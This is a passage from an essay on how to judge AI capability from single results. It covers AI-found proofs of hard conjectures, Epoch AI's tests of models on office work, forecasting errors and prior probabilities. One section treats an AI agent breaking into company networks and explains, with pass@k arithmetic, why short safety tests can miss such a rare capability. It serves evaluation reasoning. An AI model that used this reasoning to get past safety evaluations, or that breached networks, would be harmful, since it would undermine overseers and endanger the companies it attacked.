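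The discovery also doesn't make 3-SAT easier to solve in practice. For a million variables, log log n / √log n is about 0.97 (with logarithms to base 2), so even without the hidden constants the algorithm is hardly faster than trying every assignment. Fortnow (2026) predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that no version of it will ever beat the methods programmers already use.

### The Riemann hypothesis

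The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is the most famous of these results, but it is weaker evidence of what an AI model can do alone. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found the proof with Claude. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the work, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the next day.

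It is still unclear how many approaches failed first and how much the search cost. As with the other results, these figures matter for judging efficiency but not for deciding whether luck explains the proof.

Mathematicians had tried for 167 years without AI and failed, so the success probably depended on Claude's help. That doesn't show whether Claude could have succeeded without Alpöge, or with a less gifted partner. To find out, one could give the problem to the same model alone, and to the model working with several other mathematicians. But the proof is now public, so the test would only work with a copy of the model from before the announcement, without access to the web.

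The proof is also nearly impossible to read, so this success demonstrates an ability to find a proof but not the separate ability to explain it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version reached more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

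A model that is better at proving theorems isn't always better at writing up the proofs. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow (2026) judges that Claude may be worse at proving theorems than OpenAI's unreleased model but is better at writing them up. He adds that people's first versions of important proofs are often hard to follow too.

### Brilliant at proofs, below standard at the office

A person who had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis could probably also write a competent research report. The same inference about an AI model can be badly wrong, because the model's abilities may be much more uneven than a person's.

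Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch's staff graded the work by hand against that standard, giving Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They did better on other tasks, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center.

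The models tested were different from the internal models that found the proofs, and the tasks came from a single organisation with high standards. The results still show that strong benchmark scores don't guarantee good office work. An average of 82% can be worth little to an employer if every report contains a flaw that somebody has to find and fix.

Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which may help to explain the contrast with mathematics. A laboratory can run a model 1,000 times on a conjecture and use Lean to find the one proof that works. It can't do the same with research reports if the model doesn't recognise the best one, and asking a person to read all 1,000 would defeat the purpose.

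### When one success in 100 is enough to do harm

Some harmful acts need to succeed only once. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

This is pass@k with k = 100, and it explains why safety evaluators may care more about the best of many attempts than about the average. An agent that runs payroll, by contrast, has to process it correctly every time.

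| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 100 | 100 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 63% | almost 0% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 0.003% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 37% |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 90% |

An agent with a 1% success rate would be dangerous as a burglar if it could keep trying, but useless for payroll, which has to be right every time. Even an agent with a 99% success rate would probably get at least one of 100 payrolls wrong.

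The 63% figure is correct only if the attempts are independent. If one network in 100 has a weakness that the agent always finds, and the agent never finds one in the others, its average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on the same network have only a 1% chance of any success. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can raise the chance back to 63% by trying 100 different networks.

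Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker caught with probability d, and otherwise lets the attacker try again. The chance of succeeding before getting caught is

p / (p + d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding before getting caught when the risk of getting caught is also 1% per attempt, and a 9% chance when that risk is 10%. An attacker with unlimited independent attempts and no risk of getting caught would eventually succeed.

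A short safety test can miss a capability like this. An agent with a 1% success rate will fail all of ten attempts about 90% of the time, and evaluators would need to see roughly 300 failures in a row to rule out such a rate with 95% confidence. But a single success shows that the agent can break in, provided the evaluators confirm that the break-in was real and that nobody gave the agent the password. They then need to estimate how often the agent succeeds, how much each attempt costs and how many attempts an attacker could make.

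### The cost of too much doubt

People who refuse to draw conclusions from single results also make mistakes. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that the field was a long way from an AI system that could take one of his papers, fill in the details and verify the proof. He now admits he failed to imagine that AI models would find the proofs themselves in less than five years. He has stopped predicting what AI will prove next, though he still believes that P versus NP, the central open problem in his field, needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

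Most forecasters erred in the same direction, underestimating AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

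Todd's review is good evidence that forecasters were too cautious in this period, but it covers only one period. Forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores can all be too low for the single reason that AI improved faster than expected, so they are less informative than the same number of unrelated forecasts. People who always predict rapid progress also score well when progress is rapid, just as economists who always predict a crash look right when one happens. Company leaders have commercial reasons to be optimistic, which may partly explain their better score.

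The review also doesn't test how people interpret single results. Forecasters could have underestimated AI because they dismissed early successes, or because they gave them the right weight but expected progress to slow. Only the first explanation would mean that they should have given striking results more weight.

Todd's findings support a higher prior probability that a new AI system can do something its predecessors couldn't. The likelihood ratio determines how much it matters whether an observer starts with a 1% or a 10% probability that a model has some capability.

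| Likelihood ratio of the result | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (the trading account, at most) | 2% | 19% |
| 20 | 17% | 69% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The prior matters most for results of intermediate strength, like an impressive demonstration that nobody can fully check. Both observers should accept a factorization or a machine-checked proof, and both should remain unconvinced by the trading result. The higher prior should apply only where AI has improved quickly. Progress in mathematics is a weak reason to expect success at trading, where models compete against other traders and the repeated tests have found no reliable edge.

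How much evidence an observer needs also depends on the cost of a mistake. A $1 million precaution that would prevent a $20 million loss is worth taking once the probability of that loss exceeds 5%. Somebody deciding whether to let an AI agent manage $20 million should demand much stronger evidence, because overestimating the agent would be the more expensive mistake.

Waiting for more evidence can be unwise, as with 1,024-bit RSA keys. Weis considers them vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs. The running-time formula implies that breaking one would take about 30 times as much computation as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years, which 2,048 GPUs could supply in a little over five months. Someone who still protects valuable secrets with such a key should replace it now, even though one factorization doesn't show how reliably Claude could do the work again.
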